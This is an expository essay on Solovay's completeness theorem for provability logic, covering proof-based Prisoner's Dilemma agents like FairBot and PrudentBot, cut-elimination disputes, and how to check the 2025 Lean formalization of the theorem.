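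The obstacle is the lack of formalized Σ1-completeness (X → Pr(X) for every Σ1 sentence X). The special case D3, which is usually named as the obstacle, does hold, since □A → □□A is a theorem of GL. The calculation that checks a proof of X has length polynomial in the length of the proof, so IΔ0+Ω1 can prove Pr(X) → Pr(Pr(X)). But a Σ1 sentence may also include the claim that no number below x has a certain property. A direct check goes through all these numbers, and their count is exponential in the length of x.

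A better method of proof might avoid this search, but probably not in every case. If IΔ0+Ω1 proved the general fact, then every true statement that no number below x has a given easily checked property would have a proof of length polynomial in the length of x. These proofs would be short certificates, so NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Berarducci and Verbrugge note that if NP ≠ co-NP, then IΔ0+Ω1 does not prove the general fact, even for bounded formulas.

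Solovay's argument requires T to prove that certain comparisons of proofs are provable if they are true. One such comparison is that the smallest proof of ¬λ_2 comes before any proof of ¬λ_3, which means that no smaller number proves ¬λ_3. Verbrugge and Visser showed that if NP ≠ co-NP, bounded arithmetic does not prove this principle for comparisons of proofs in general. Their result concerns a single statement about all pairs of sentences, so it does not rule out that the principle holds for suitably chosen Solovay sentences.

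Pakhomov hopes that a technique so different from Solovay's may help with some open problems in provability logic, and cites a list by Beklemishev and Visser. But the explicit sentences also refer to a smallest proof. Pakhomov conjectures that sentences of this kind give completeness for all finitely axiomatizable extensions of IΔ0+Exp. The conjecture does not cover IΔ0+Ω1, which lacks exponentiation.

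## Proof-based agents: which half of the theorem each claim uses

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies provability logic to game theory. It studies agents that choose a move according to what PA proves about their opponent. The paper describes these agents with formulas of GL, derives results in GL and translates them into arithmetic. The translation requires only soundness, the easy half of Solovay's theorem.

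These agents defect when no proof exists, so a claim that an agent defects is usually also a claim that PA fails to prove something. For the agents in the paper, such claims do not need completeness, the hard half of the theorem, even though completeness is about what PA fails to prove.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the opponent does, although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

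Now suppose each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code before choosing. J. V. Howard, R. Preston McAfee and Moshe Tennenholtz each described a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against all other programs. If both players submit copies of it, neither gains by submitting a different program instead. But if someone adds a comment to one copy, the two programs no longer match, and both defect.

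Barasz and colleagues replace comparing code with searching for a proof. Their agent FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise.

Formally, an agent is an arithmetical formula X with at most one free variable. Substituting the code of another agent Y for the variable gives the sentence [X(Y)]. X cooperates with Y if this sentence is true and defects if it is false. FairBot has to refer to its own code, and the fixed-point lemma makes this possible.

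In arithmetical sentences about agents, □ abbreviates Pr and ⊥ abbreviates 0 = 1, while ⊤ stands for any tautology. PA proves the following for every opponent X:

- **CooperateBot:** [CB(X)] ↔ ⊤
- **DefectBot:** [DB(X)] ↔ ⊥
- **FairBot:** [FB(X)] ↔ □[X(FB)]
- **PrudentBot:** [PB(X)] ↔ □[X(PB)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB)])

PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The second condition prevents PrudentBot from cooperating with CooperateBot, which cooperates with every opponent.

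### FairBot against itself

Let p be the sentence [FB(FB)]. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves p ↔ □p. Each FairBot's proof search seems to depend on the other's success, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a bounded version of this match, and none gave a correct argument for the right answer at first.

In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. PA proves □p → p, so by Löb's theorem it proves p. In GL, the corresponding theorem is

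(p ↔ □p) ∧ □(p ↔ □p) → p.

□p follows from the second conjunct by Löb's axiom, and together with the first conjunct it gives p. By soundness, PA proves this formula with [FB(FB)] substituted for p. PA also proves both conjuncts, the second by D1, so it proves [FB(FB)].

The remaining step is from "PA proves that FairBot cooperates" to "FairBot cooperates". FairBot cooperates whenever this proof exists, and Löb's theorem shows that it exists. FairBot would therefore cooperate with itself even if PA had some false theorems. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) assumes for this step that the formal system is sound, meaning that its theorems are true, which is more than the match requires.

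Soundness matters for the claim that FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Barasz and colleagues note that a version of FairBot that looks for proofs in PA + ¬Con(PA) still cooperates with a version that uses PA + Con(PA). But the version that uses PA + ¬Con(PA) can be exploited by an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that this opponent cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates, but the opponent defects because PA is consistent.

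The result also depends on what an agent does when it finds no proof. Suppose an agent cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects, and let p be the statement that this agent cooperates with itself. Then PA proves p ↔ ¬□¬p, and therefore □¬p → ¬p. By Löb's theorem, PA proves ¬p, so the agent defects against itself.

### FairBot against DefectBot

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. Since [DB(FB)] is equivalent to ⊥, PA proves

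[FB(DB)] ↔ □⊥.

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA is inconsistent. This equivalence needs only the definitions and soundness. Concluding that FairBot defects also requires the consistency of PA, ¬□⊥, which neither GL nor PA proves.

We assume, from outside PA, that PA is consistent. In modal terms, this assumption takes us from GL to S, the logic of the true laws, which has □⊥ → ⊥ as an axiom. The argument uses only the easy half of Solovay's second theorem, that every realization of a theorem of S is true.

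PA therefore cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA + Con(PA) can. This is why PrudentBot uses the stronger theory for its second test.

### PrudentBot against FairBot

Let a be [PB(FB)] and b be [FB(PB)]. The definitions give

- b ↔ □a;
- a ↔ □b ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[FB(DB)]).

Since [FB(DB)] is equivalent to □⊥, as shown above, the second conjunct for a is equivalent to □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥). PA proves this, so a ↔ □b. Now □(a ∧ b) implies □a and □b. The first gives b and the second gives a, so PA proves □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b). By Löb's theorem, PA proves a ∧ b, and both agents cooperate.

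This derivation again needs only soundness. The consistency of PA appears only as a hypothesis inside a box, and the conclusion does not require assuming it.

If PrudentBot instead uses PA for both tests, the second conjunct becomes □¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ by Löb's theorem. Since □⊥ implies □b, we get a ↔ □⊥ and b ↔ □□⊥. Both agents defect, provided PA does not prove its own inconsistency.

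The table applies the same method to other matches. The second column gives a formula equivalent to the cooperation of the agent named first.

| Match | It cooperates if | Its move | Assumption about PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | ⊤ | cooperates | none |
| FairBot against CooperateBot | ⊤ | cooperates | none |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | defects | PA is consistent |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | ⊤ | cooperates | none |
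| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | ⊤ | cooperates | none |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | defects | PA is consistent |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | defects | PA does not prove its own inconsistency |

One negative result in the paper also needs only soundness. Suppose an agent X bases its move only on what PA proves about the opponent's move against X, without testing the opponent against a third agent. Then [X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)]) for some formula φ whose variable occurs only inside boxes. If FairBot cooperates with X, PA proves [X(FB)]. By D1, PA also proves □[X(FB)], which is equivalent to [FB(X)]. PA therefore proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does, so φ([FB(X)]) and φ(⊤) are provably equivalent. Since PA proves [X(FB)], it also proves φ(⊤), which is equivalent to [X(CB)]. Such an agent cannot get FairBot to cooperate and also defect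 against CooperateBot, so PrudentBot's reference to DefectBot is essential.

### Why every outcome is letterless

Every formula in the second column of the table is letterless. Barasz and colleagues prove that this holds for all modal agents. X is a modal agent if there are a modal formula φ and simpler modal agents Y_1 to Y_n such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

[X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y_1)], ..., [Z(Y_n)]).

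Every variable of φ must occur only inside boxes. All four agents above are modal. The program that recognizes exact copies of itself is not modal, because it distinguishes between opponents that behave the same but have different code.

Suppose that X and Y are modal agents that do not refer to other agents. Substituting the formula for Y into the formula for X gives

[X(Y)] ↔ φ_X(φ_Y([X(Y)])).

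So the sentence [X(Y)], which we call s, satisfies an equation s ↔ φ(s). Since p occurs in φ(p) only inside boxes, the modal fixed-point theorem gives a formula ψ without p such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). Since p is the only variable of φ, ψ is letterless. Boolos, in *The fixed point theorem* (1993, online 2010), credits the fixed-point theorem to de Jongh and Sambin, who found it independently.

We still have to show that s is equivalent to ψ, since PA might have several sentences that satisfy the equation. Two variables are enough to express uniqueness in GL. Let E(p) be the conjunction of p ↔ φ(p) and □(p ↔ φ(p)). Then GL proves

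E(p) ∧ E(q) → (p ↔ q).

If E(p) and E(q) are true at a world of a finite GL-model, they are also true at every world accessible from it, because the accessibility relation is transitive. At each of these worlds, including the first, the truth value of p depends only on its values at worlds accessible from there, and the same holds for q. By induction on rank, p and q agree at all these worlds, so by Segerberg's theorem GL proves that E(p) and E(q) together imply p ↔ q.

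By soundness, PA proves this formula with s substituted for p and ψ for q. It also proves the assumptions, so it proves s ↔ ψ. For agents that refer to simpler agents, we first find the letterless formulas for the simpler matches and substitute them. The argument uses both halves of Segerberg's theorem but only soundness, the easy half, of Solovay's.

Saitou and Noguchi mechanized a version of the fixed-point theorem that compares ψ only with other modal formulas. Because [X(Y)] is an arithmetical sentence, a mechanized account of these agents would also need to include the formula with two variables.

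### Calculating a match by rank

The truth value of a letterless formula at a world depends only on the world's rank. A world of rank r can access worlds of every rank below r and no others, so □B is true at rank r exactly if B is true at all lower ranks. If n is the lowest rank where B is false, □B and □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ are both true at exactly ranks 0 to n, so they are equivalent. If B is true at every rank, □B is equivalent to ⊤.

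We can therefore replace each boxed part of a letterless formula, working from the inside out, with ⊤ or some □ⁿ⊥. Boolos's *On GL* (1993, online 2010), a chapter of *The Logic of Provability*, opens with this normal form theorem: GL proves every letterless formula equivalent to a truth-functional combination of formulas □ⁿ⊥. According to Arbital's *Provability logic*, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether GL proves a letterless formula.

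The same calculation finds letterless fixed points, as *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, a page on the Alignment Forum, points out. For example, Barasz and colleagues define a family of slower agents called WaitFairBot. The simplest member cooperates if PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. Let w be its cooperation with FairBot, and x be FairBot's cooperation with it. Then

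w ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □x and x ↔ □w.

At rank 0, every boxed formula is true, so w is false and x is true. We can then work upwards one rank at a time.

| Rank | w | x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true |
| 1 | true | false |
| 2 and above | false | false |

So w is equivalent to □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥, and x to □⊥. The formula for w means that PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. The Solovay sentence σ_1 in the three-world example means the same thing, but here the sentence comes from two simple agents, without the function h.

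If PA is Σ1-sound, it proves none of the sentences □ⁿ⊥, so all are false. We can find each agent's actual move by replacing each □ⁿ⊥ in the normal form with ⊥, or by looking at the normal form's truth value at all sufficiently high ranks. Both w and x are false, so both agents defect.

Boolos reached the same conclusion about letterless sentences without using agents. His *On deciding the truth of certain statements involving the notion of consistency* (1976, online 2014) took up a problem Harvey Friedman had posed about sentences built from the consistency of PA. His *1-Consistency and the Diamond* (1985) states that 1-consistency settles the truth value of every sentence built from 0 = 1 with connectives and the provability predicate. A theory is 1-inconsistent if it proves that some number lacks a primitive recursive property but also proves, for each particular number, that it has the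 property. For PA, 1-consistency is the same as Σ1-soundness, because PA proves every true statement that a particular number has such a property.

### Completeness without Solovay sentences

Claims about matches can also concern what PA fails to prove, such as the claim that PA does not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Since match outcomes are letterless, we need completeness only for letterless formulas, which has a short proof: if GL does not prove a letterless formula A, then PA does not prove it either.

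1. By Segerberg's theorem, A is false at some world of a finite GL-model. Let n be the rank of that world. Since A is letterless, it is false at every world of rank n in every model.
2. The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ is false only at worlds of rank n. So A implies it at every world of every finite GL-model, and by Segerberg's theorem GL proves A → (□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥).
3. By soundness, PA proves the same implication.
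4. If PA proved A, it would prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥. This has the form □X → X, so by Löb's theorem PA would prove □ⁿ⊥.
5. But a Σ1-sound theory proves no sentence of the form □ⁿ⊥, so PA does not prove A.

A letterless formula has no variables, so there are no arithmetical sentences to choose. No step constructs a sentence for each world of the model, and the only self-reference is in the proof of Löb's theorem.

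For the match between FairBot and DefectBot, A is ¬□⊥ and n is 0. Step 4 then becomes the statement that if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove ⊥. So the argument extends Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from this letterless sentence to every letterless sentence that GL does not prove.

The proof agrees with Boolos's treatment. In his normal form theorem, normal forms are built only from the sentences □ⁿ⊥, and a formula's trace, the set of ranks where it fails, determines the formula up to equivalence in GL. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) has a similar result for a language that adds constants for particular arithmetical sentences. There too, once every formula has a normal form built from the constants and the formulas □ⁿ⊥, arithmetical completeness depends only on arithmetical soundness.

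### Claims that need the full theorem

Any arithmetical sentence is an agent that ignores its opponent and cooperates exactly if the sentence is true, so FairBot's opponents need not be modal agents. A general law about these opponents therefore contains variables that can stand for any sentence. If GL proves the law, soundness is enough to establish it for all opponents. If GL does not prove it, completeness is needed to conclude that PA fails to prove it for some opponents.

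The following law shows the difference. It concerns two opponents Y and Z, and says that PA proves at least one of these implications:

- If Y and FairBot cooperate with each other, then Z cooperates with FairBot.
- If Z and FairBot cooperate with each other, then Y cooperates with FairBot.

With p for [Y(FB)] and q for [Z(FB)], FairBot's own moves are □p and □q, and the law is

□((p ∧ □p) → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p).

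If Y and Z are modal agents, p and q are letterless. Suppose p first fails at rank m, and q holds at every lower rank. Then p ∧ □p is true only at ranks below m, where q is also true. The first implication therefore holds at every rank, and PA proves it. If q fails first, the second implication holds, and if neither p nor q ever fails, both implications hold. So PA proves the law for every pair of modal agents.

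This formula is the axiom that GL.3 adds to GL. The conjuncts p and q on the left are necessary because, without them, setting both variables to ⊥ would reduce the formula to □⊥, which GL.3 does not prove.

The law fails at world 1 of the three-world model, so Solovay's theorem gives a pair of opponents for which PA does not prove it. One cooperates exactly if σ_2 is true, and the other exactly if σ_3 is true. The law is also false for this pair. In PA, σ_2 implies ¬σ_3. It also implies that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that PA proves σ_2. The first implication is thus equivalent in PA to ¬σ_2, and the second is equivalent to ¬σ_3 for the same reason, but PA proves neither ¬σ_2 nor ¬σ_3.

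Solovay's theorem guarantees that suitable sentences exist for every law that GL does not prove, though a logician might construct them by hand for a single law. Here, the uniform version of the theorem gives one fixed list of opponents for all such laws. Boolos attributes that version to Artemov, Leivant, Montagna and himself.

### How work on agents cites Solovay

Barasz and colleagues state the arithmetical soundness of GL as a theorem, citing Per Lindström's 1996 survey of provability logic. They use the theorem to prove that fixed points are unique in PA and that match outcomes are letterless. They don't state completeness, and their bibliography includes Boolos's book but not Solovay's paper. Critch doesn't cite Solovay either.

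*A primer on provability logic*, a later post on the results used in this research, states both halves of the theorem without mentioning Solovay. It uses completeness to transfer rules of inference from PA to GL. For instance, suppose GL proves □A → A. By soundness, PA proves every realization of this formula. By Löb's theorem, PA proves every realization of A, so by completeness GL proves A.

This shows how one can avoid memorizing the rules of GL, but the rule that infers A from □A → A does not depend on Solovay's theorem. Necessitation turns □A → A into □(□A → A), Löb's axiom gives □A, and modus ponens gives A. The post notes that its examples are rules of GL anyway.

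Arbital's *Solovay's theorems of arithmetical adequacy for GL*, which LessWrong also hosts, presents soundness and completeness together under Solovay's name. In this usage, it is correct to say that the agents rely on "Solovay's theorem", but they rely on soundness, not on the completeness result that Solovay proved in 1976. The results about modal agents would stand even if his completeness proof had a gap.

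### Agents with limited time

The agents described so far can use proofs of any length, so no physical computer can run them, as Critch points out. Barasz and colleagues say that bounded versions of all their theorems hold with the right parameters, but do not work these out.

Critch proves a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let □_k X mean that X has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a formula with k as its only free variable. Suppose the theory proves, for all k, that □_f(k) p(k) implies p(k). If the computable function f grows fast enough, there is a number K such that the theory proves p(k) for every k > K. How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof the theory needs to show that a given proof exists, relative to the length of the given proof. Critch expects this relationship to be roughly linear in well-designed systems, in which case any f that grows faster than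 log k is enough. Critch adapts the usual proof of Löb's theorem by using a fixed point with a parameter and counting characters at each step.

Now let FairBot_k search only proofs of at most k characters, and let p(k) be the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with itself. By the definition of the agent, □_k p(k) implies p(k), so FairBot_k cooperates with itself for all sufficiently large k. The theorem gives no explicit threshold for k. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different search limits, provided each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and raises its search limit enough as the opponent's code gets longer. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists a 2019 version of Critch's paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

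Bounded search also changes the match against DefectBot. If PA is consistent, then for each k, PA can prove that FairBot_k defects by checking that no text of at most k characters is a proof of 0 = 1. Gödel's theorem no longer prevents this, but the check grows exponentially with k, so an opponent with a similar search limit may not find such a proof. The letterless calculation therefore does not carry over directly to bounded agents. Critch suggests that perhaps all theorems of GL have bounded counterparts, which would extend soundness to bounded agents, but not completeness.

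## What is taken on trust, with and without a machine-checked proof

Given Löb's theorem and the derivability conditions, anyone can check the soundness of GL in a few minutes. Completeness takes much longer to check because it depends on facts about the function h that must be provable in PA. Until April 2025, people who used completeness relied on published proofs and on the logicians who had read them. The Lean proof removes most of this reliance, but readers still have to trust some software and a set of definitions.

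### The evidence before 2025

Solovay's proof appeared in 1976, and many textbooks, surveys and lecture notes have presented it since. These presentations vary the construction and the assumptions, so writing them meant working through the lemmas again. Some still contain small errors. For example, Japaridze and de Jongh's argument that h stays at 0 assumes more than their statement of the theorem allows.

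Logicians have also spent decades adapting the construction to other logics. Becker and Sierra Miranda list the main cases, including ER and GLP. No class of Kripke frames fits GLP exactly, so Japaridze used two Kripke models, each with some of the properties that the proof needs. Ignatiev and Beklemishev later used models of weaker logics. Each of them had to show again that an arithmetical theory can mirror the models, and this work would probably have exposed a serious flaw in Solovay's idea.

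But proofs based on the same idea can contain the same mistake. Pakhomov's proof is better evidence because it constructs the sentences differently, and Becker and Sierra Miranda describe it as a notable exception in a field that otherwise follows Solovay. The theorem also agrees with the special cases that have elementary proofs, such as letterless formulas and theories of height 1.

All this made it very unlikely that the theorem was false. It gave less assurance that any particular written proof was complete, and several results close to Solovay's show that a theorem can be true even when a written proof of it is incomplete.

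### The dispute over cut elimination

Syntactic cut elimination turns any derivation with cuts in the sequent calculus for GL into one without them. To show that this procedure ends, logicians usually follow Gentzen and replace each cut with cuts that are smaller either in the size of the cut formula or in the combined height of the two derivations above the cut.

In GL this method runs into trouble when the cut formula is □B and both derivations end with the box rule. The derivation on the left then ends with the step from

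□B, Γ, □Γ ⇒ B to □Γ ⇒ □B.

To replace the cut on □B with a cut on the smaller formula B, we have to remove the extra □B on the left of the upper sequent. The obvious way is to cut the lower sequent against the upper one, but that is another cut on □B, and the combined height may be larger than before. Neither the size of the cut formula nor the combined height has to decrease, so the procedure might never end.

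Daniel Leivant proposed a proof in 1981, but Valentini soon found a counterexample to it. In *The modal logic of provability* (1983), Valentini gave a different proof, six pages long, using a third measure called width. Roughly, the width of a cut is the number of box-rule steps above it whose lower sequent still contains a copy of the cut formula that leads down to the cut. Goré and Ramanayake explain in *Valentini's cut-elimination for provability logic resolved* that this proof was hard to trust because Valentini wrote out only the case described above and asserted that the new measure made no difference to the others. In fact, the standard steps for those cases can increase the width of cuts further down.

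The logician Moen later tried to rewrite the proof for multisets, which record how often each formula occurs, and concluded that this was impossible. Moen presented a derivation and claimed that Valentini's procedure never finishes on it. This prompted a search for new proofs. Sara Negri gave one using labels for Kripke worlds. Grigori Mints gave another but, according to Goré and Ramanayake, did not state how to handle one of the difficult cases.

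Goré and Ramanayake resolved the question on paper in 2008. They defined width precisely, showed that the increases do no harm, and extended the proof to multisets, which required a new argument for one case. They also concluded that Moen had tested a simpler procedure than Valentini's, one that logicians already knew to be insufficient. *Cut-Elimination for Provability Logic by Terminating Proof-Search* (Goré, Ramanayake and Shillito, 2021) reports that the proofs were later verified in Isabelle/HOL.

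Accounts differ on what ended the dispute. Becker and Sierra Miranda credit the machine-checked version, while Saitou and Noguchi credit the paper by Goré and Ramanayake. That paper answered Moen's objection, but with another intricate argument about width. With the machine check, nobody had to rely on having followed that argument correctly. *Syntactic Cut-Elimination for Provability Logic GL via Nested Sequents* (Maniwa and Kashima, 2025) avoids width by changing the form of the sequents, and returns to the usual two measures.

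### Errors that mechanization exposed

In 2016 Brighton published a much simpler proof of cut elimination for GL. It relies on the claim that each sequent's derivations have a maximum height. When Goré and colleagues mechanized the argument in Coq, they found that this claim fails if one reads sequents as pairs of sets in the usual way. The rule for implications on the right derives ⇒ p → q from p ⇒ q. It also derives ⇒ p → q from p ⇒ q, p → q, because adding p → q to a set that already contains it changes nothing. One can therefore apply the rule backwards to the same formula forever. Goré and colleagues avoided the problem by using multisets and obtained a more direct proof.

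Another case is uniform interpolation for GL. Craig's interpolation theorem says that if GL proves A → B, then there is a formula C, containing only variables that A and B share, such that GL proves A → C and C → B. C generally depends on both A and B, but a uniform interpolant depends only on A and the variables to be removed, and it works for every B that does not contain those variables. In 2016 Marta Bílková published a proof for GL that constructs uniform interpolants with a sequent calculus. Férée and co-authors mechanized this proof in Rocq in 2024 and found what they called "an incompleteness in it", which Saitou and Noguchi call an error. The mechanized proof uses a corrected construction.

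None of these cases involved a false theorem. Goré and Ramanayake point out that one can easily show with Kripke models that GL does not need the cut rule. The dispute was about whether a particular procedure terminates. Logicians re-examined these proofs because someone doubted them or wanted to mechanize them, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often published proofs contain errors.

These examples do show that specialists can disagree for years about a six-page proof, and that a published construction can contain an error that readers miss. Each time, the problem was in details that the author had treated as routine. Solovay's proof has fewer cases, and many more people have reworked it. But presentations of it also omit the tedious derivations in PA which show that h obeys its rules, as well as most of the proof of D3. The Lean proof adds most in these omitted parts, because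 an oversight like Valentini's could most easily have gone unnoticed there.

Saitou and Noguchi report no error in Solovay's argument. Since they do not say how they define the Solovay sentences, their work confirms the theorem but not necessarily the proof in the 1976 paper.

### What a reader of the Lean proof still trusts

Lean's kernel checks the finished proof, so a reader does not have to trust the tactics or whoever wrote the code, human or AI. The reader still has to trust the kernel, the compiler that compiles it, and the computer that runs it.

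Lean also has three standard axioms, which most classical mathematics in Lean uses:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: related objects become equal when one forms the quotient by the relation.
- `Classical.choice`: one can choose an element from any non-empty type.

The kernel cannot check whether the definitions mean what a reader expects. The final theorem for PA is the equation `LogicGL = PA.provabilityLogic`, but a plausible name can be given to a wrong definition. To find out what the right-hand side means, a reader has to follow the definitions from the provability logic through realizations, the standard provability predicate and coded derivations to the formula that defines PA's axioms.

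### Why the choice of predicate matters

A Rosser predicate shows how a small change in this chain would change the theorem. Define

R(x) := there is a proof p of x, and no number smaller than p is a proof of the negation of x.

If PA is consistent, R is true of exactly the sentences that PA proves, because a provable sentence has no refutation and so the extra condition excludes nothing. R also satisfies D1, because given a proof p of X, PA can prove R(X) by checking the finitely many numbers below p.

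The difference appears when PA refutes X. Let q be the code of a refutation. PA can check that no number up to q codes a proof of X. Any proof of X must therefore have a code larger than q, so the refutation makes R(X) false. So PA proves ¬R(X), and in particular ¬R(0 = 1), the consistency statement for R.

Suppose we now translate the box as R. With ⊥ for A, Löb's axiom becomes

R(R(0 = 1) → 0 = 1) → R(0 = 1).

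PA refutes R(0 = 1), so it proves R(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By D1, PA then proves the left-hand side of the displayed sentence, but it refutes the right-hand side. So PA refutes an instance of an axiom of GL, and soundness fails. Completeness also fails, because PA proves the translation of ¬□⊥ under every realization, but GL does not prove ¬□⊥.

Saitou and Noguchi's library contains both predicates, and its translation function accepts either. It also contains two general theorems about a predicate B and the consistency sentence `B.con`. The theorem `con_unprovable` states that T does not prove `B.con` if B satisfies D2 and D3, while `kreisel_remark` states that T does prove it if B instead satisfies the Rosser condition, Ros. Both are correct, but they would seem contradictory to a reader who looked only at their conclusions.

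A reader does not have to study every line of the definition of Pr, because the library contains theorems that would probably fail if an important definition were wrong.

| Definition | What could be wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| PA | a false or missing axiom | PA is Σ1-sound; the theorem also covers every other Σ1-sound, Δ1-definable theory that contains IΣ1 |
| "T proves X" | an incorrect or missing rule | Gödel's completeness theorem: T proves exactly what is true in all its models |
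| Pr | the right sentences but the wrong laws | D1, D2 and D3 |
| Realization | the wrong predicate for the box | reading the definition, which is a few lines long |
| GL | an extra or missing axiom | ten equivalent descriptions, some of which use only finite models |

PA consists of 17 basic axioms, the axioms for equality, and induction for every formula. If one of the induction axioms were missing by mistake, the Lean theorem would be about a slightly weaker theory, but it would still be true. The check in the third row excludes R, because if R satisfied D2 and D3, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem would apply to it and PA would not prove ¬R(0 = 1).

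The formalization also differs slightly from the textbooks. It gives GL the extra axiom □A → □□A, and its Lean version of PA includes the order relation and general laws such as x + y = y + x, where many books start from the successor function. Neither difference affects which of their shared sentences the theories prove, but the reader has to know this from elsewhere or prove it.

### The strength of Lean's logic

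Lean proves that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do if it is consistent. Every proof of Solovay's completeness theorem needs some strength beyond PA. PA proves, using a one-world model, that GL does not prove ⊥. If PA also proved the completeness theorem, it would prove that PA does not prove 0 = 1, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Lean is much stronger than Solovay's theorem for PA requires. The theorem needs only that PA is Σ1-sound. Saitou and Noguchi expect that Lean could easily accommodate even the assumption that ZFC, standard set theory with the axiom of choice, has a countable transitive model, which is a stronger assumption than the consistency of ZFC.

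Lean's surplus strength probably makes little difference to whether we should believe the theorem. Solovay's method computes a realization f from each formula A that GL does not prove, so we can state completeness as a claim about all pairs of numbers (A, p), with formulas coded as numbers: if GL does not prove A, then p does not code a PA-proof of f(A). If this claim were false, Lean could confirm a counterexample by calculation, and a Lean proof of the claim would then make Lean's logic inconsistent. To believe the claim on the basis of a Lean proof, we therefore need to trust only that Lean's logic is consistent, not that everything it proves about infinite sets is true.

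The strength matters to someone who wants a proof from minimal assumptions. The Lean proof does not show that PA plus its Σ1-soundness is enough, so that still has to come from the proofs on paper.

### How an outsider can check the result

Saitou and Noguchi have published fixed versions of their code for the incompleteness theorems and for provability logic, both tagged v1. Someone who wants to check the theorem without relying on them can proceed as follows.

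1. **Build the fixed version.** The repository records which versions of Lean and Mathlib it needs. During the build, Lean's kernel checks every proof again.
2. **Print the axioms.** The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of the theorem, lists every axiom on which the proof depends, directly or through other results. The theorem for PA is `LogicGL.eq_provabilityLogic_peano_arithmetic`. If the proof used a `sorry` anywhere, the list would include `sorryAx`. This is more reliable than searching the files, because the repository does contain unfinished proofs of other results.
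3. **Read the statement.** This means following the definitions to the point where they are familiar or where a theorem in the table above vouches for them.
4. **Run another checker.** The program `lean4checker` sends the compiled proofs through Lean's kernel again. It can detect a declaration that entered the library without a check, but it shares any bug in the kernel. Lean4Lean and nanoda are separate implementations of the checking rules, written in Lean and Rust, so they are less likely to have the same bug.

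A proof without `sorry` can still depend on additional axioms, and Saitou and Noguchi don't print a list of axioms for the main theorems, so the second step is worth carrying out. They also don't mention running a separate checker.

Their preprint doesn't list a journal or conference. They thank four people for comments on an early draft, including Taishi Kurahashi, who works on provability predicates. Peer review would matter less here than for a proof on paper, since a referee doesn't have to verify the proof's steps. It would still help with the third step, because judging whether a definition is the standard one takes knowledge of the field.

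### From the program to the formula

Solovay's theorem, whether or not its proof is machine-checked, applies to an agent only if a modal formula describes that agent correctly. Barasz and colleagues define agents as arithmetical formulas, so the equivalence [FB(X)] ↔ □[X(FB)] holds by the definition of FairBot. For a program running on a computer, one has to show that its behaviour matches an arithmetical formula and that PA proves the equivalence for this formula.

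A seemingly harmless change to the program can break the match. Suppose a programmer, to save time, writes a version of FairBot that goes through all proofs in order and stops at the first proof either that the opponent cooperates or that it does not. The program cooperates in the first case. If PA is consistent, this search gives the same answer as FairBot's for any given sentence about the opponent, but the formula that describes the new program uses the Rosser predicate R instead of Pr.

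This matters when the program plays against a copy of itself. Let p be the sentence that it cooperates. For the original FairBot, PA proves p ↔ Pr(p), and by Löb's theorem it proves p. For the new version, PA proves p ↔ R(p), but this equivalence does not determine whether p is true. Both 0 = 0 and 0 = 1 satisfy it, since PA proves R(0 = 0) and ¬R(0 = 1). Whether the new program cooperates with itself may depend on details such as the order in which it examines proofs.

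Other mismatches are easier to notice. A real search has a time limit, so its formula needs a bounded version of the box. The proof checker may accept an invalid proof, or the program may search for a proof of the wrong sentence. A formal account of the programming language and a mechanized proof that the program does what the formula describes could rule out the last two errors. But no proof in arithmetic can show that the source code an agent receives is the code its opponent runs.
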